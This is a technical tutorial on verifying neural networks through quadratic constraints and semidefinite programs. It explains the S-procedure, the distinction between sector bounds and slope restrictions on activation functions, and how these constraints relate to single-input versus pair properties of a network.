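# Pointwise Sector Constraints and Incremental Constraints on Pairs of Inputs

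## Replacing activation functions by quadratic inequalities

A feedforward neural network is a function that alternates two operations. One is an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The other is an activation function, a fixed scalar function φ that acts on each coordinate separately. With $\ell$ hidden layers the network reads

$$x^0 = x,\qquad x^{k+1} = \Phi(W^k x^k + b^k)\ \text{ for } k=0,\dots,\ell-1,\qquad f(x) = W^\ell x^\ell + b^\ell .$$

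The matrices $W^k$ contain the weights and the vectors $b^k$ contain the biases, where the superscript $k$ is the layer index, not a power. Φ applies the same function φ to every coordinate, which makes it a repeated nonlinearity. Each coordinate of a hidden layer is a neuron, which takes an input $v$ and outputs $z = \varphi(v)$. Two common choices of φ are the ReLU, $\max(0,v)$, and the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(v)$.

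Verifying a network means proving that every input in some set leads to an acceptable output. For an image classifier, the set might contain all images whose pixels differ from those of a given photograph by at most ε, and an output is acceptable if the label stays the same. Such a set is infinite, so testing individual inputs cannot prove that every output is acceptable.

### A network with two neurons

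A very small example comes from Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, who needed a minimal counterexample to a published theorem. It has one input, two tanh neurons and one output:

$$W^0=\begin{bmatrix}-1\\-1\end{bmatrix},\quad b^0=\begin{bmatrix}-1\\1\end{bmatrix},\quad W^1=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1\end{bmatrix},\quad b^1=-0.5 .$$

The neurons receive $v_1=-x-1$ and $v_2=-x+1$, and the output is $-z_1+z_2-0.5$. Because tanh is odd, this simplifies to

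$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5 .$$

On the interval from $-\pi/2$ to $\pi/2$, the network approximates the cosine with a maximum error of 0.0843. Further out, it flattens towards −0.5. Its derivative is positive to the left of zero and negative to the right, so its maximum is $f(0)=2\tanh(1)-0.5\approx 1.023$. Comparing an approximate method's result with this exact value shows how much the method loses.

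### Why exact analysis is hard

School calculus is enough to verify a network with two neurons, but not larger networks. The activation function φ is what makes them difficult. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that if φ is the identity, verification reduces to a linear program, which is easy to solve.

With ReLU, each neuron is either off or on, and the number of on/off patterns can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Verification is then NP-complete, so every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, even with a single input, checking whether the output of a width-4 network stays at or above ½ on the interval [0,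 1] is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for questions about every input.

It isn't even clear that an exact verification algorithm exists for tanh networks. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that an algorithm for verifying all networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic activation exists if and only if there is an algorithm for deciding all statements about the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Tarski posed the latter problem in the 1950s, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still lists a positive answer as a conjecture. Allowing a small error tolerance makes verification decidable, but Bournez and colleagues show that this version is NP-complete for tanh networks of width 6.

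*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes complete verifiers, which always settle the question but need exponential time in the worst case, from incomplete verifiers, which solve an easier, relaxed problem and sometimes end without an answer. Verifiers that use quadratic inequalities are incomplete.

### Quadratic constraints

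The method replaces the activation function φ with some inequalities that it satisfies. For example, $z=\tanh(v)$ always lies between 0 and v, so $z(v-z)\ge 0$. This is called a sector bound because the graph lies between two lines through the origin. The value z also lies between −1 and 1, so $1-z^2\ge 0$. Anything that follows from these two inequalities is true of tanh and of every other function that satisfies them. This generality is the method's strength and also its main drawback, because a property that fails for some other function in the class cannot be proved from these inequalities, even if it holds for tanh.

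Written with a matrix, a quadratic constraint is the statement that

$$\begin{bmatrix} v\\ z\\ 1\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} Q \begin{bmatrix} v\\ z\\ 1\end{bmatrix}\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every } v,\ \text{with } z=\varphi(v),$$

where $Q$ is a fixed symmetric matrix. The two inequalities for tanh correspond to

$$Q_{\text{sector}}=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&-2&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad Q_{\text{bound}}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&-1&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix},$$

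which multiply out to $2z(v-z)$ and $1-z^2$.

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, note that the constant 1 in the vector departs from the usual definition in robust control. They added it so that the form can express bounds and other affine facts. A quadratic form without the constant takes the same value at $(v,z)$ and $(-v,-z)$, so no collection of such forms can distinguish the ReLU from its mirror image $-\max(0,-v)$, as Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*. With the constant, the three inequalities $z\ge 0$, $z\ge v$ and $z(v-z)\ge 0$ determine the ReLU exactly.

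### The S-procedure

What remains is to draw conclusions from constraints of this kind. Take a single neuron about which only $1-z^2\ge 0$ is known, and suppose the goal is to prove $z\le 1$. (The goal is obvious here, which makes the mechanism easy to see.) The following identity holds for every real number $z$:

$$\tfrac12\,(1-z^2)+(z-1)\;=\;-\tfrac12\,(z-1)^2 .$$

The right-hand side is never positive, and the first term on the left is never negative when $z$ is an actual output of the neuron. So the second term, $z-1$, cannot be positive, which is what we wanted to show.

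The general argument has the same three parts. Let ξ be a vector that collects the network's input, the outputs of all its neurons and a final 1. Let $q_1(\xi)\ge0,\dots,q_m(\xi)\ge0$ be valid quadratic constraints, and let $h(\xi)$ be the negated goal, a quadratic function that is positive exactly when the goal fails. If there are weights $\lambda_j\ge 0$ such that

$$\lambda_1 q_1(\xi)+\dots+\lambda_m q_m(\xi)+h(\xi)\ \le\ 0\qquad\text{for every vector } \xi ,$$

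then the goal holds. For any ξ that the network can really produce, the weighted constraints add up to something nonnegative, which leaves $h(\xi)\le 0$. This is the S-procedure, and the weights are its multipliers. The inequality has to hold for all vectors ξ, including those that no input of the network produces. That sounds like a needlessly strong demand, but it is what gets rid of φ: the condition mentions only the matrices.

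For the two-neuron network, the identity for $z_2$ and its mirror image for $z_1$ add up to

$$\tfrac12(1-z_1^2)+\tfrac12(1-z_2^2)+\bigl(f(x)-1.5\bigr)=-\tfrac12(z_1+1)^2-\tfrac12(z_2-1)^2 ,$$

so $f(x)\le 1.5$ for every $x$. The true maximum is 1.023. Could a cleverer choice of weights, or the sector bound as an extra constraint, close the gap? No. The saturation function, which equals $v$ between −1 and 1 and stays at ±1 beyond, satisfies both inequalities, and with saturation in place of tanh the network's output at $x=0$ is exactly 1.5. Any proof from these two constraints covers that network too. Knowing that every chord of the graph has a slope between 0 and 1 would not help either, because saturation has that property as well.

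A better bound needs inequalities that fit tanh more closely. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) generate candidate inequalities from sample points and then prove that each one holds on a whole interval. This gives nine constraints per tanh neuron instead of the two above. On random tanh networks of 27 sizes, the output intervals were between 38.7% and 94.8% wider with the two generic constraints than with the nine.

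Even when a goal follows from the quadratic constraints, the S-procedure can fail to prove it. De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty (2021), in *A fresh geometrical look at the general S-procedure*, call the step from weights to goal trivial and place the whole difficulty in the converse, which is showing that suitable weights exist whenever the goal follows from the constraints. Such weights do exist when there is a single quadratic constraint that some point satisfies strictly, and when all the functions involved are affine, which is the classical Farkas lemma behind linear programming. With several quadratic constraints they may not exist, as *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces* (2021) also notes, and a network supplies at least one constraint for every neuron.

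ReLU networks give an idea of how large that loss is, since their constraints describe each neuron exactly and the S-procedure is the only remaining source of loss. In 2019 Fazlyab and colleagues bounded the largest output of random ReLU networks with ten inputs, averaging over 100 networks of each depth. With one hidden layer, the exact maximum averaged 1.07 and their bound 1.12. With two layers, the exact maximum averaged 2.04 and their bound 2.52, while a linear-programming relaxation gave 7.62. The exact method took 0.04 seconds with one layer and 26 seconds with two, and they report no exact values for deeper networks.

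### What a semidefinite program returns

Nobody finds the weights by hand for a network of realistic size. A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive semidefinite if $\xi^\top M\xi\ge 0$ for every vector ξ, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalue. It is negative semidefinite, written $M\preceq 0$, if $-M$ is positive semidefinite. The condition of the S-procedure is then a single matrix inequality. For neuron $i$, let $E_i$ be the matrix that recovers $(v_i,z_i,1)$ from ξ; it exists because $v_i$ is an affine function of the input and of earlier neurons' outputs. In the example $\xi=(x,z_1,z_2,1)$, and the first row of $E_1$ is $(-1,0,0,-1)$. To prove $f(x)\le d$ one needs

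$$M(\lambda,d)=\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}\,E_i^\top Q_j E_i+H(d)\ \preceq\ 0,\qquad \lambda_{ij}\ge0,$$

where $\xi^\top H(d)\,\xi=f(x)-d$. If only inputs from a certain set matter, quadratic constraints on $x$ join the sum in the same way; $r^2-x^2\ge0$, for instance, restricts the input to $[-r,r]$.

The unknowns λ and $d$ enter $M$ linearly. *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* (Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 1993) describes how many kinds of control problems take this form and reports that computers solve them very efficiently. Minimising $d$ subject to $M\preceq0$ is a semidefinite program (SDP), which is convex, so a solver doesn't get stuck in local optima.

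The one-neuron case shows what the solver does. With a general weight λ, the largest value of $\lambda(1-z^2)+z-d$ over all $z$ is $\lambda+\tfrac{1}{4\lambda}-d$. A weight of 1 therefore proves only $z\le1.25$, and so does a weight of ¼. The best choice is ½, which gives $d=1$ and the matrix

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\end{bmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and −1. An SDP solver returns these numbers: the smallest $d$ that it can certify and the multipliers that certify it. The multipliers are the proof, and anyone can check them by computing eigenvalues, without trusting the solver (though rounding errors call for some care). If the solver reports that no multipliers exist for a given $d$, the network may still respect the bound.

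In practice, the size of the network limits this approach. *(DNN)^2* (2026) notes that the number of free variables in a semidefinite relaxation grows with the square of the network's size, so memory runs out early. More constraints per neuron also increase the running time. For the largest networks that Khalife and colleagues tested, with 40 inputs and six hidden layers of 64 neurons, the average time was 17.6 seconds with the two generic constraints and 378 seconds with the nine fitted ones.

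### Lurye systems and the origin in control

All of this is older than its use on neural networks. Control engineers had long faced systems that are linear except for one awkward component, such as a valve that saturates. A Lurye system is the standard model: a linear dynamical system in feedback with a static nonlinearity,

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bz_k,\qquad v_k=Cx_k,\qquad z_k=\Phi(v_k),$$

where $k$ now counts time steps and $x_k$ is the state. A recurrent neural network has this shape, and so does a linear plant under the control of a network with one hidden layer and no biases. To prove that the state dies out, one looks for a positive definite matrix $P$ such that the "energy" $x_k^\top P x_k$ falls at every step. The S-procedure applies with the change in energy as $h$, and the solver searches for $P$ together with the multipliers.

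*Parameter-Dependent S-Procedure And Yakubovich Lemma* lists Yakubovich's 1962 paper on matrix inequalities in automatic control and Kalman's 1963 paper on Lurye's problem. *The S-Procedure via Dual Cone Calculus* (2013) dates Yakubovich's paper on the S-procedure to 1971. Fazlyab and colleagues credit the quadratic constraints to robust control, the study of systems with uncertain components, and cite Megretski and Rantzer's 1997 paper on integral quadratic constraints. They find the transfer to deep networks natural because a network behaves like a time-varying dynamical system, with the layer number as the time step and the same nonlinearity at each step.

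### Values or differences

Control theory also passed on a second way to fill in the vector. Vahedi Noori and colleagues define the two versions side by side. For a symmetric matrix $M$, the first requires

$$\begin{bmatrix} v\\ \Phi(v)\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} M\begin{bmatrix} v\\ \Phi(v)\end{bmatrix}\ge 0\qquad\text{for every } v,$$

and the second, an incremental quadratic constraint, requires

$$\begin{bmatrix} v-v'\\ \Phi(v)-\Phi(v')\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} M\begin{bmatrix} v-v'\\ \Phi(v)-\Phi(v')\end{bmatrix}\ge 0\qquad\text{for every } v \text{ and } v' .$$

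A pointwise sector constraint and an incremental constraint can use the same matrix, although the first relates one input to its output and the second relates two inputs to the difference between their outputs. The solver receives only matrices, so it handles both constraints the same way, and the algebra of the S-procedure is valid for either. What a finished certificate proves therefore depends on whether the entries of the vector are values or differences of values, which can't be determined from the matrices.

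## Sector bounds and slope restrictions, and when one implies the other

For a single neuron, the usual constraint on values is the sector bound, and the usual constraint on differences is the slope restriction. Both confine a ratio to an interval [α, β], and they are easy to confuse because for ReLU and tanh that interval is [0, 1] in both cases. A slope restriction implies a sector bound if φ(0) = 0. The converse is false unless α = β, in which case φ must be linear.

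### Two definitions, one matrix

Let α ≤ β be real numbers. A function φ satisfies the sector bound [α, β] if

$$\alpha\ \le\ \frac{\varphi(v)}{v}\ \le\ \beta\qquad\text{for every } v\neq 0 .$$

The ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the point $(v,\varphi(v))$, so the graph lies between the lines $z=\alpha v$ and $z=\beta v$. A number $r$ lies between α and β exactly when $(r-\alpha)(\beta-r)\ge0$. Putting $r=\varphi(v)/v$ and multiplying by $v^2$, which is positive, gives the product form

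$$\bigl(\varphi(v)-\alpha v\bigr)\bigl(\beta v-\varphi(v)\bigr)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Write $p=\alpha\beta$ and $s=\alpha+\beta$ for the product and the sum of the two limits. Multiplying out and doubling then gives the quadratic form

$$\begin{bmatrix} v\\ \varphi(v)\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} M\begin{bmatrix} v\\ \varphi(v)\end{bmatrix}\ \ge\ 0,\qquad M=\begin{bmatrix}-2p&s\\ s&-2\end{bmatrix}.$$

A function φ satisfies the slope restriction [α, β] if every chord of its graph has a slope in that interval:

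$$\alpha\ \le\ \frac{\varphi(v)-\varphi(v')}{v-v'}\ \le\ \beta\qquad\text{for every } v\neq v' .$$

Write $\Delta v=v-v'$ and $\Delta z=\varphi(v)-\varphi(v')$. The same two steps, this time multiplying by $(\Delta v)^2$, lead to

$$(\Delta z-\alpha\,\Delta v)(\beta\,\Delta v-\Delta z)\ge0,\qquad \begin{bmatrix}\Delta v\\ \Delta z\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} M\begin{bmatrix}\Delta v\\ \Delta z\end{bmatrix}\ge0 .$$

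*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses the same matrix to define sector bounds and slope restrictions. For the interval [0, 1], this matrix is the upper left block of $Q_{\text{sector}}$ from the previous section.

For tanh at the single input 1, the vector is (1, 0.762) and the quadratic form equals 0.363. For the two inputs 2 and 1, the vector of differences is (1, 0.202) and the form equals 0.323. Both values are nonnegative, as the sector and incremental constraints require.

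The three ways of writing a sector bound differ slightly at zero. The ratio is undefined there, so it does not constrain φ(0). The product form at $v=0$ becomes $-\varphi(0)^2\ge0$, which forces φ(0) = 0. The forms agree if φ is continuous, because $|\varphi(v)|$ is at most a constant times $|v|$ for nonzero $v$, so φ(0) must be zero. The slope restriction does not constrain φ(0). Its product form becomes $0\ge0$ when $v=v'$, and adding a constant to φ does not change any chord slope.

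If a function is differentiable everywhere, bounds on its derivative also bound the slopes of its chords. *Neural network based control of unknown nonlinear systems via contraction analysis* (Yin, De Persis and colleagues, 2025) obtains slope limits this way, using the mean value theorem, by which the slope of a chord equals the derivative at some point between its ends. Conversely, bounds on the chord slopes also bound the derivative, because the derivative is a limit of those slopes. ReLU has a corner at zero, so it requires a generalised derivative, which takes every value from 0 to 1 at that point. *Zames-Falb Multipliers* (Turner, 2021), a tutorial on stability tests for Lurye systems, uses a generalised derivative to define slope restriction.

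A whole layer of neurons needs one more step. Nobody can divide by a vector, so the ratio form drops out, but the product and quadratic forms survive. Each neuron $i$ contributes its own inequality with its own weight $\lambda_i\ge0$. With the weights on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, their sum is

$$\begin{bmatrix}\Delta v\\ \Delta z\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{bmatrix}-2p\Lambda&s\Lambda\\ s\Lambda&-2\Lambda\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\Delta v\\ \Delta z\end{bmatrix}\ge0 ,$$

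where Δv and Δz are now vectors. Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, use the case α = 0, β = 1 to build image classifiers with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant. The same matrix works for sector bounds if the vector holds values instead of differences. (This is for a diagonal Λ; weights that link different neurons need separate treatment, which comes later.)

### From slopes to sectors

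Suppose φ satisfies the slope restriction [α, β] and φ(0) = 0. The slope restriction holds for every pair of inputs, so it holds for the pair $v$ and $v'=0$:

$$\alpha\ \le\ \frac{\varphi(v)-\varphi(0)}{v-0}=\frac{\varphi(v)}{v}\ \le\ \beta .$$

This is the sector bound with the same limits. In a parenthesis, Turner gives the whole proof and notes that the converse is not generally true.

There is a more general version that needs no assumption about φ(0). Pick any input $r$ as a reference and define

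$$\psi_r(u)=\varphi(r+u)-\varphi(r) .$$

The graph of $\psi_r$ is the graph of φ after a shift that moves the point $(r,\varphi(r))$ to the origin. The claim is that φ satisfies the slope restriction [α, β] if and only if $\psi_r$ satisfies the sector bound [α, β] for every $r$. To prove it, write out the ratio that the sector bound limits:

$$\frac{\psi_r(u)}{u}=\frac{\varphi(r+u)-\varphi(r)}{(r+u)-r} .$$

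This is the slope of the chord between the inputs $r$ and $r+u$. As $r$ ranges over all real numbers and $u$ over all nonzero ones, $(r+u,\,r)$ ranges over all pairs of distinct inputs, so both statements consist of the same inequalities. Fazlyab and colleagues state the direction from slopes to sectors in their paper on safety verification.

Under a sector bound, the graph lies between two lines with slopes α and β that cross at the origin. Under a slope restriction, the graph stays between the lines even if their crossing point is moved to any other point on the graph.

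Some analyses need a sector bound about only one point. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, study a system whose equilibrium need not be zero. They pass the equilibrium state through the controller layer by layer to find the input $v_*$ to each neuron, then bound the activation function by a sector about $(v_*,\varphi(v_*))$, which they call an offset sector. In the 2025 paper, Yin and colleagues cannot do this because they don't know their system's equilibrium. They give this as their reason for requiring the inequality at all pairs of points.

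A sector bound about a known reference point can be tighter than a slope restriction. About the point (1, tanh 1), the function tanh lies in the sector [0, 0.82], since the steepest chord from that point ends near $v=-0.46$ and has a slope of about 0.816. A slope restriction must also cover short chords near the origin, whose slopes come arbitrarily close to 1, so its upper limit must be at least 1.

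### When φ(0) is not zero

The sigmoid, $\sigma(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$, shows that a slope restriction does not imply a sector bound without the condition φ(0) = 0. Its derivative, $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, is positive and reaches its maximum of ¼ at $v=0$, so its slopes lie in [0, ¼], a narrower interval than for ReLU or tanh. But it lies in no finite sector about the origin, because $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ and the ratio $\sigma(v)/v$ is therefore unbounded near zero. The ratio is 50.25 at $v=0.01$ and −49.75 at $v=-0.01$, and it grows without limit in both directions closer to zero. The product form of the sector condition also fails, since at $v=0$ it becomes $-\tfrac14\ge0$ for every choice of α and β.

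Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) show in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that softmax, which turns a vector of $n$ scores into $n$ probabilities, satisfies the incremental quadratic constraint with limits 0 and 1. But softmax, too, violates the corresponding pointwise constraint. At the zero vector it outputs $1/n$ in every coordinate, so the constraint would require $-1/n\ge0$.

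The repair is to recentre the function at the point (0, ½). The function $\sigma(v)-\tfrac12$, which equals $\tfrac12\tanh(v/2)$, passes through the origin and has the same slopes as before, so it satisfies the sector bound [0, ¼]. A network can absorb the change without computing anything different, because the next layer's bias takes up the constant:

$$W\sigma(v)+b\;=\;W\bigl(\sigma(v)-\tfrac12\mathbf 1\bigr)+\bigl(b+\tfrac12 W\mathbf 1\bigr),$$

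where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. Another option is to leave the network alone and use the constant 1 in the vector $(v,z,1)$. The inequality $(z-\tfrac12)\bigl(\tfrac14 v-(z-\tfrac12)\bigr)\ge0$, doubled, has the matrix

$$Q=\begin{bmatrix}0&\tfrac14&-\tfrac18\\[2pt] \tfrac14&-2&1\\[2pt] -\tfrac18&1&-\tfrac12\end{bmatrix}.$$

The third row and column of the matrix specify where the sector is centred. These entries are unnecessary for the slope restriction because the constant cancels in a difference.

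A bias has the same effect as a nonzero φ(0). The second neuron of the two-neuron network receives $-x+1$. As a function of $u=-x$, its output is $\tanh(u+1)$, which is 0.762 at $u=0$. This shifted function lies in no finite sector about the origin, although tanh itself lies in the sector [0, 1]. One can state the sector bound in terms of the full input $v=u+1$, with the constant 1 carrying the bias, or recentre at the point (1, tanh 1). A bias doesn't affect slope bounds on chords, because it shifts both inputs by the same amount. Pauli and colleagues use this in *LipKernel*, where their training method constrains the weights but leaves the biases free.

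### A sector bound does not limit the slope

To disprove the converse, one function is enough. Let

$$\varphi(v)=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } |v|\le 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The ratio $\varphi(v)/v$ is 1 inside the interval and 0 outside, so φ satisfies the sector bound [0, 1]. The inputs 1 and 1.001 have outputs 1 and 0, so the chord between them has slope −1000. Moving the second input closer to 1 makes the chord arbitrarily steep. The quadratic form for [0, 1] equals −2.002 at the difference vector (0.001, −1), which violates the slope restriction because the form must be nonnegative for every pair of inputs.

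This function and ReLU both satisfy the sector bound with equality, since $z(v-z)=0$ for every $v$. Fazlyab and colleagues observe that ReLU lies on the boundary of the sector [0, 1], and they use the equation as part of their description of ReLU. The equation alone does not distinguish ReLU from a function with jumps. The affine inequality $z\ge v$ excludes the cut-off function, which outputs 0 at $v=2$.

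One might suspect that the jump is to blame. It isn't, as a smooth function shows:

$$\varphi(v)=\frac{v\,(1+\sin v^2)}{2},\qquad \varphi'(v)=\frac{1+\sin v^2}{2}+v^2\cos v^2 .$$

The ratio $\varphi(v)/v=(1+\sin v^2)/2$ lies between 0 and 1, but the derivative is unbounded above and below. It equals $v^2+\tfrac12$ where $v^2$ is an even multiple of π and $\tfrac12-v^2$ where $v^2$ is an odd multiple. The graph swings between the two bounding lines, which move apart as $v$ grows while the swings get shorter, so the graph must become steeper. Between $v\approx9.948$ and $v\approx10.105$ it climbs from 0 to 10.105, an average slope of about 64. This function has finite slope limits on any bounded interval, whereas the cut-off function has none on any interval that contains 1 in its interior.

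Knowing that φ never decreases rules out negative slopes but not steep positive ones. A quantiser, which rounds every number towards zero to a multiple of a fixed step, never decreases and lies in the sector [0, 1]. With a step of 1, it maps 0.999 to 0 and 1 to 1, so the chord between those points has slope 1000. Quantisers matter in practice because devices with little memory store a network's weights and data in rounded form. Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020) bound the resulting error in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, but their table of function properties lists the quantiser as slope-restricted, which is wrong for chords. The mistake probably comes from their definition, which bounds the derivative. The quantiser's derivative is 0 wherever it exists, and it doesn't exist at the jumps.

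None of these functions would make a sensible activation function, but the difference also matters for SiLU, a widely used activation function given by $\varphi(v)=v\,\sigma(v)$ with the sigmoid σ. The ratio $\varphi(v)/v$ is the sigmoid, so SiLU satisfies the sector bound [0, 1]. But SiLU dips below zero for negative inputs and then rises again, and its slopes run from about −0.10 to 1.10. Using the sector limits as slope limits would therefore give a false constraint. Fazlyab and colleagues write in the Lipschitz paper that all activation functions used in deep learning satisfy a slope restriction with α ≥ 0, and in the safety paper that all the common ones are gradients of convex functions. Both statements amount to saying that φ never decreases, so SiLU is an exception to both.

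When both conditions hold and φ(0) = 0, the smallest sector always lies within the smallest slope interval, because the chords from the origin, which determine the sector, are a subset of the chords that determine the slope interval. The sector can be strictly smaller, as it is for SiLU, so it is clearer to use separate letters for the sector limits and the slope limits. *Amplitude-Dependent Bode Diagrams via Scaled Relative Graphs* (2026) writes the slope limits as $a$ and $b$, the sector limits as $c$ and $d$, and puts a ∂ in front of an interval of slopes. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-time Lure Systems with Slope-restricted Odd Monotonic Nonlinearities* (2015) assumes both a sector [0, ξ] and a slope interval [0, μ], and uses inequalities from both.

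The smallest closed intervals for the functions in this section are as follows.

| Function | φ(0) | Sector about the origin | Slope interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, max(0, v) | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Leaky ReLU, max(av, v) with 0 < a < 1 | 0 | [a, 1] | [a, 1] |
| tanh | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Sigmoid | ½ | none | [0, ¼] |
| Sigmoid minus ½ | 0 | [0, ¼] | [0, ¼] |
| SiLU | 0 | [0, 1] | about [−0.10, 1.10] |
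| v for \|v\| ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | [0, 1] | none |
| v(1 + sin v²)/2 | 0 | [0, 1] | none |
| Quantiser | 0 | [0, 1] | none |

Published lists don't always agree with these values. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) gives the same sectors for ReLU, leaky ReLU and tanh, but both papers by Fazlyab and colleagues give the sigmoid the slope interval [0, 1], which is correct but loose. The simplest Lipschitz bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices by the largest slope in each hidden layer, so using the loose limit multiplies that bound by four for each hidden layer. The exponential linear unit equals $v$ for positive inputs and $a(e^v-1)$ for negative ones. In the safety paper, Fazlyab and colleagues give it the interval [0, 1], for both slopes and the sector, whenever $a>0$. This is a more serious mistake, because the slope just left of zero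 is close to $a$, so the interval is correct only for $a\le1$.

### Names that mislead

Most of the confusion comes from vocabulary, because the word "sector" has two uses. In "φ lies in the sector [0, 1]" it means the region between two lines through the origin, while in "φ is slope-restricted in the sector [0, 1]" it means the interval of permitted slopes. In the safety paper, Fazlyab and colleagues define sector bounds with the first phrase and then, directly afterward, define slope restriction with the second. In the Lipschitz paper, Fazlyab and colleagues define "slope-restricted on [α, β]" but state both main theorems for functions "slope-restricted in the sector [α, β]". A reader who takes this for a sector bound gets a false theorem, which would give a Lipschitz constant to the cut-off function even though that function has a jump.

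The habit persists. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, define slope restriction on an interval and later call that interval the "activation sector". They also abbreviate "incremental quadratic constraints" to IQCs. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the term "incremental IQCs", where the I in IQC stands for "integral", as it usually does in control theory.

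"Slope" also has two uses. The 2015 paper on discrete-time Lurye systems describes sector bounds as limits on the "global slope" of a function, meaning the ratio $\varphi(v)/v$, and contrasts them with limits on the "local slope". Only limits on the local slope are slope restrictions in the sense used here.

An "incremental sector condition" is usually a slope restriction under another name. *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (2025) uses the term for the function $q(v)=v-\sigma(v)$, where σ is a neuron's activation function, and the inequality

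$$\Delta q\,(\Delta v-h\,\Delta q)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

This is the product form with limits 0 and $1/h$, so every chord of $q$ has a slope between 0 and $1/h$, and every chord of σ has a slope between $1-1/h$ and 1. The condition holds for all pairs of inputs when $h=1$, but only for pairs in a bounded interval when $h>1$. *Development of a velocity form for a class of RNNs* (2025) uses the same term in the same sense, and the "incremental sector bound" of Yin and colleagues (2025) also lets both points vary.

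*Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (Pauli, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) uses "incremental sector" for two different conditions. It calls slope restriction an incremental sector condition, but its "local incremental sector bounds" are offset sectors, because they compare each neuron's input $v$ only with its steady-state value $v_*$. When a new setpoint moves the steady state, the user therefore generally has to compute these bounds again. Slope limits on a fixed interval would not change, because they already cover every reference point in it. The loose wording does not affect the paper's global stability theorem, because ReLU and tanh have slopes in [0, 1], which gives a valid sector about any steady state.

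Quoting a claim without the assumptions made earlier in the text can also make it false. Li and colleagues write that a slope-restricted function "is also sector bounded". This is true in their paper because their definition begins by assuming φ(0) = 0, and their table accordingly lists "Sigmoid − ½" instead of the sigmoid. Without that assumption, the ordinary sigmoid is a counterexample.

A similar mistake is easy to make with *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025), which defines incremental quadratic constraints for two arguments $x$ and $y$ and then obtains ordinary ones "by omitting the argument y". Omitting $y$ leaves $\varphi(x)$ in the vector, while setting $y=0$ leaves $\varphi(x)-\varphi(0)$, so the two agree only if $\varphi(0)=0$. The vector also lists the output before the input, which swaps the diagonal entries of the matrix. Copying the matrix for $[0,1]$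 from *Reach-SDP* without making that swap would give the constraint $2v(z-v)\ge0$. This requires the ratio $z/v$ to be at least 1, which tanh violates at every nonzero input.

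## Properties of a single input and properties of pairs

Whether a proof needs constraints on values or on differences depends on the property to be proved. We can tell which kind it needs by working out what a counterexample to the property would consist of.

A single input can refute an output bound. In the two-neuron network, $f(0)\approx1.023$, which refutes $f(x)\le 1$. Refuting a Lipschitz bound takes a second input, because the constant function with the value $f(0)$ agrees with $f$ at 0 and satisfies every Lipschitz bound. This constant function also never decreases, so it takes a second input to refute the claim that $f$ never decreases or the claim that its output is the same everywhere. The same is true of the claim that $f$ never maps two inputs to the same output, because the function $x+f(0)$ has this property and also agrees with $f$ at 0.

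A property is a single-input property if one input can violate it, and a pair property if a violation takes two inputs that are both free to vary. A fixed-reference property lies in between, because it compares every input with one known input. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) applies the same test to robustness. One run of the network is enough to expose a violation of robustness around a fixed input, but a counterexample to robustness at every input must be a pair of inputs.

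In the table, ∀ stands for "for every".

| Property | Statement | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Output bound | $\forall x\in X:\ f(x)\le d$ | one input |
| Reachable set inside $S$ | $\forall x\in X:\ f(x)\in S$ | one input |
| Invariance of $S$ under $x_{k+1}=g(x_k)$ | $\forall x\in S:\ g(x)\in S$ | one state |
| Robustness around a known $x_0$ | $\forall x:\ \lVert x-x_0\rVert\le\varepsilon\Rightarrow x$ has the label of $x_0$ | one input, given the label of $x_0$ |
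| Lipschitz bound | $\forall x,x'\in X:\ \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\le L\lVert x-x'\rVert$ | two inputs |
| Monotonicity | $\forall x,x':\ x\le x'\Rightarrow f(x)\le f(x')$ | two inputs |
| Injectivity | $\forall x,x':\ x\ne x'\Rightarrow f(x)\ne f(x')$ | two inputs |
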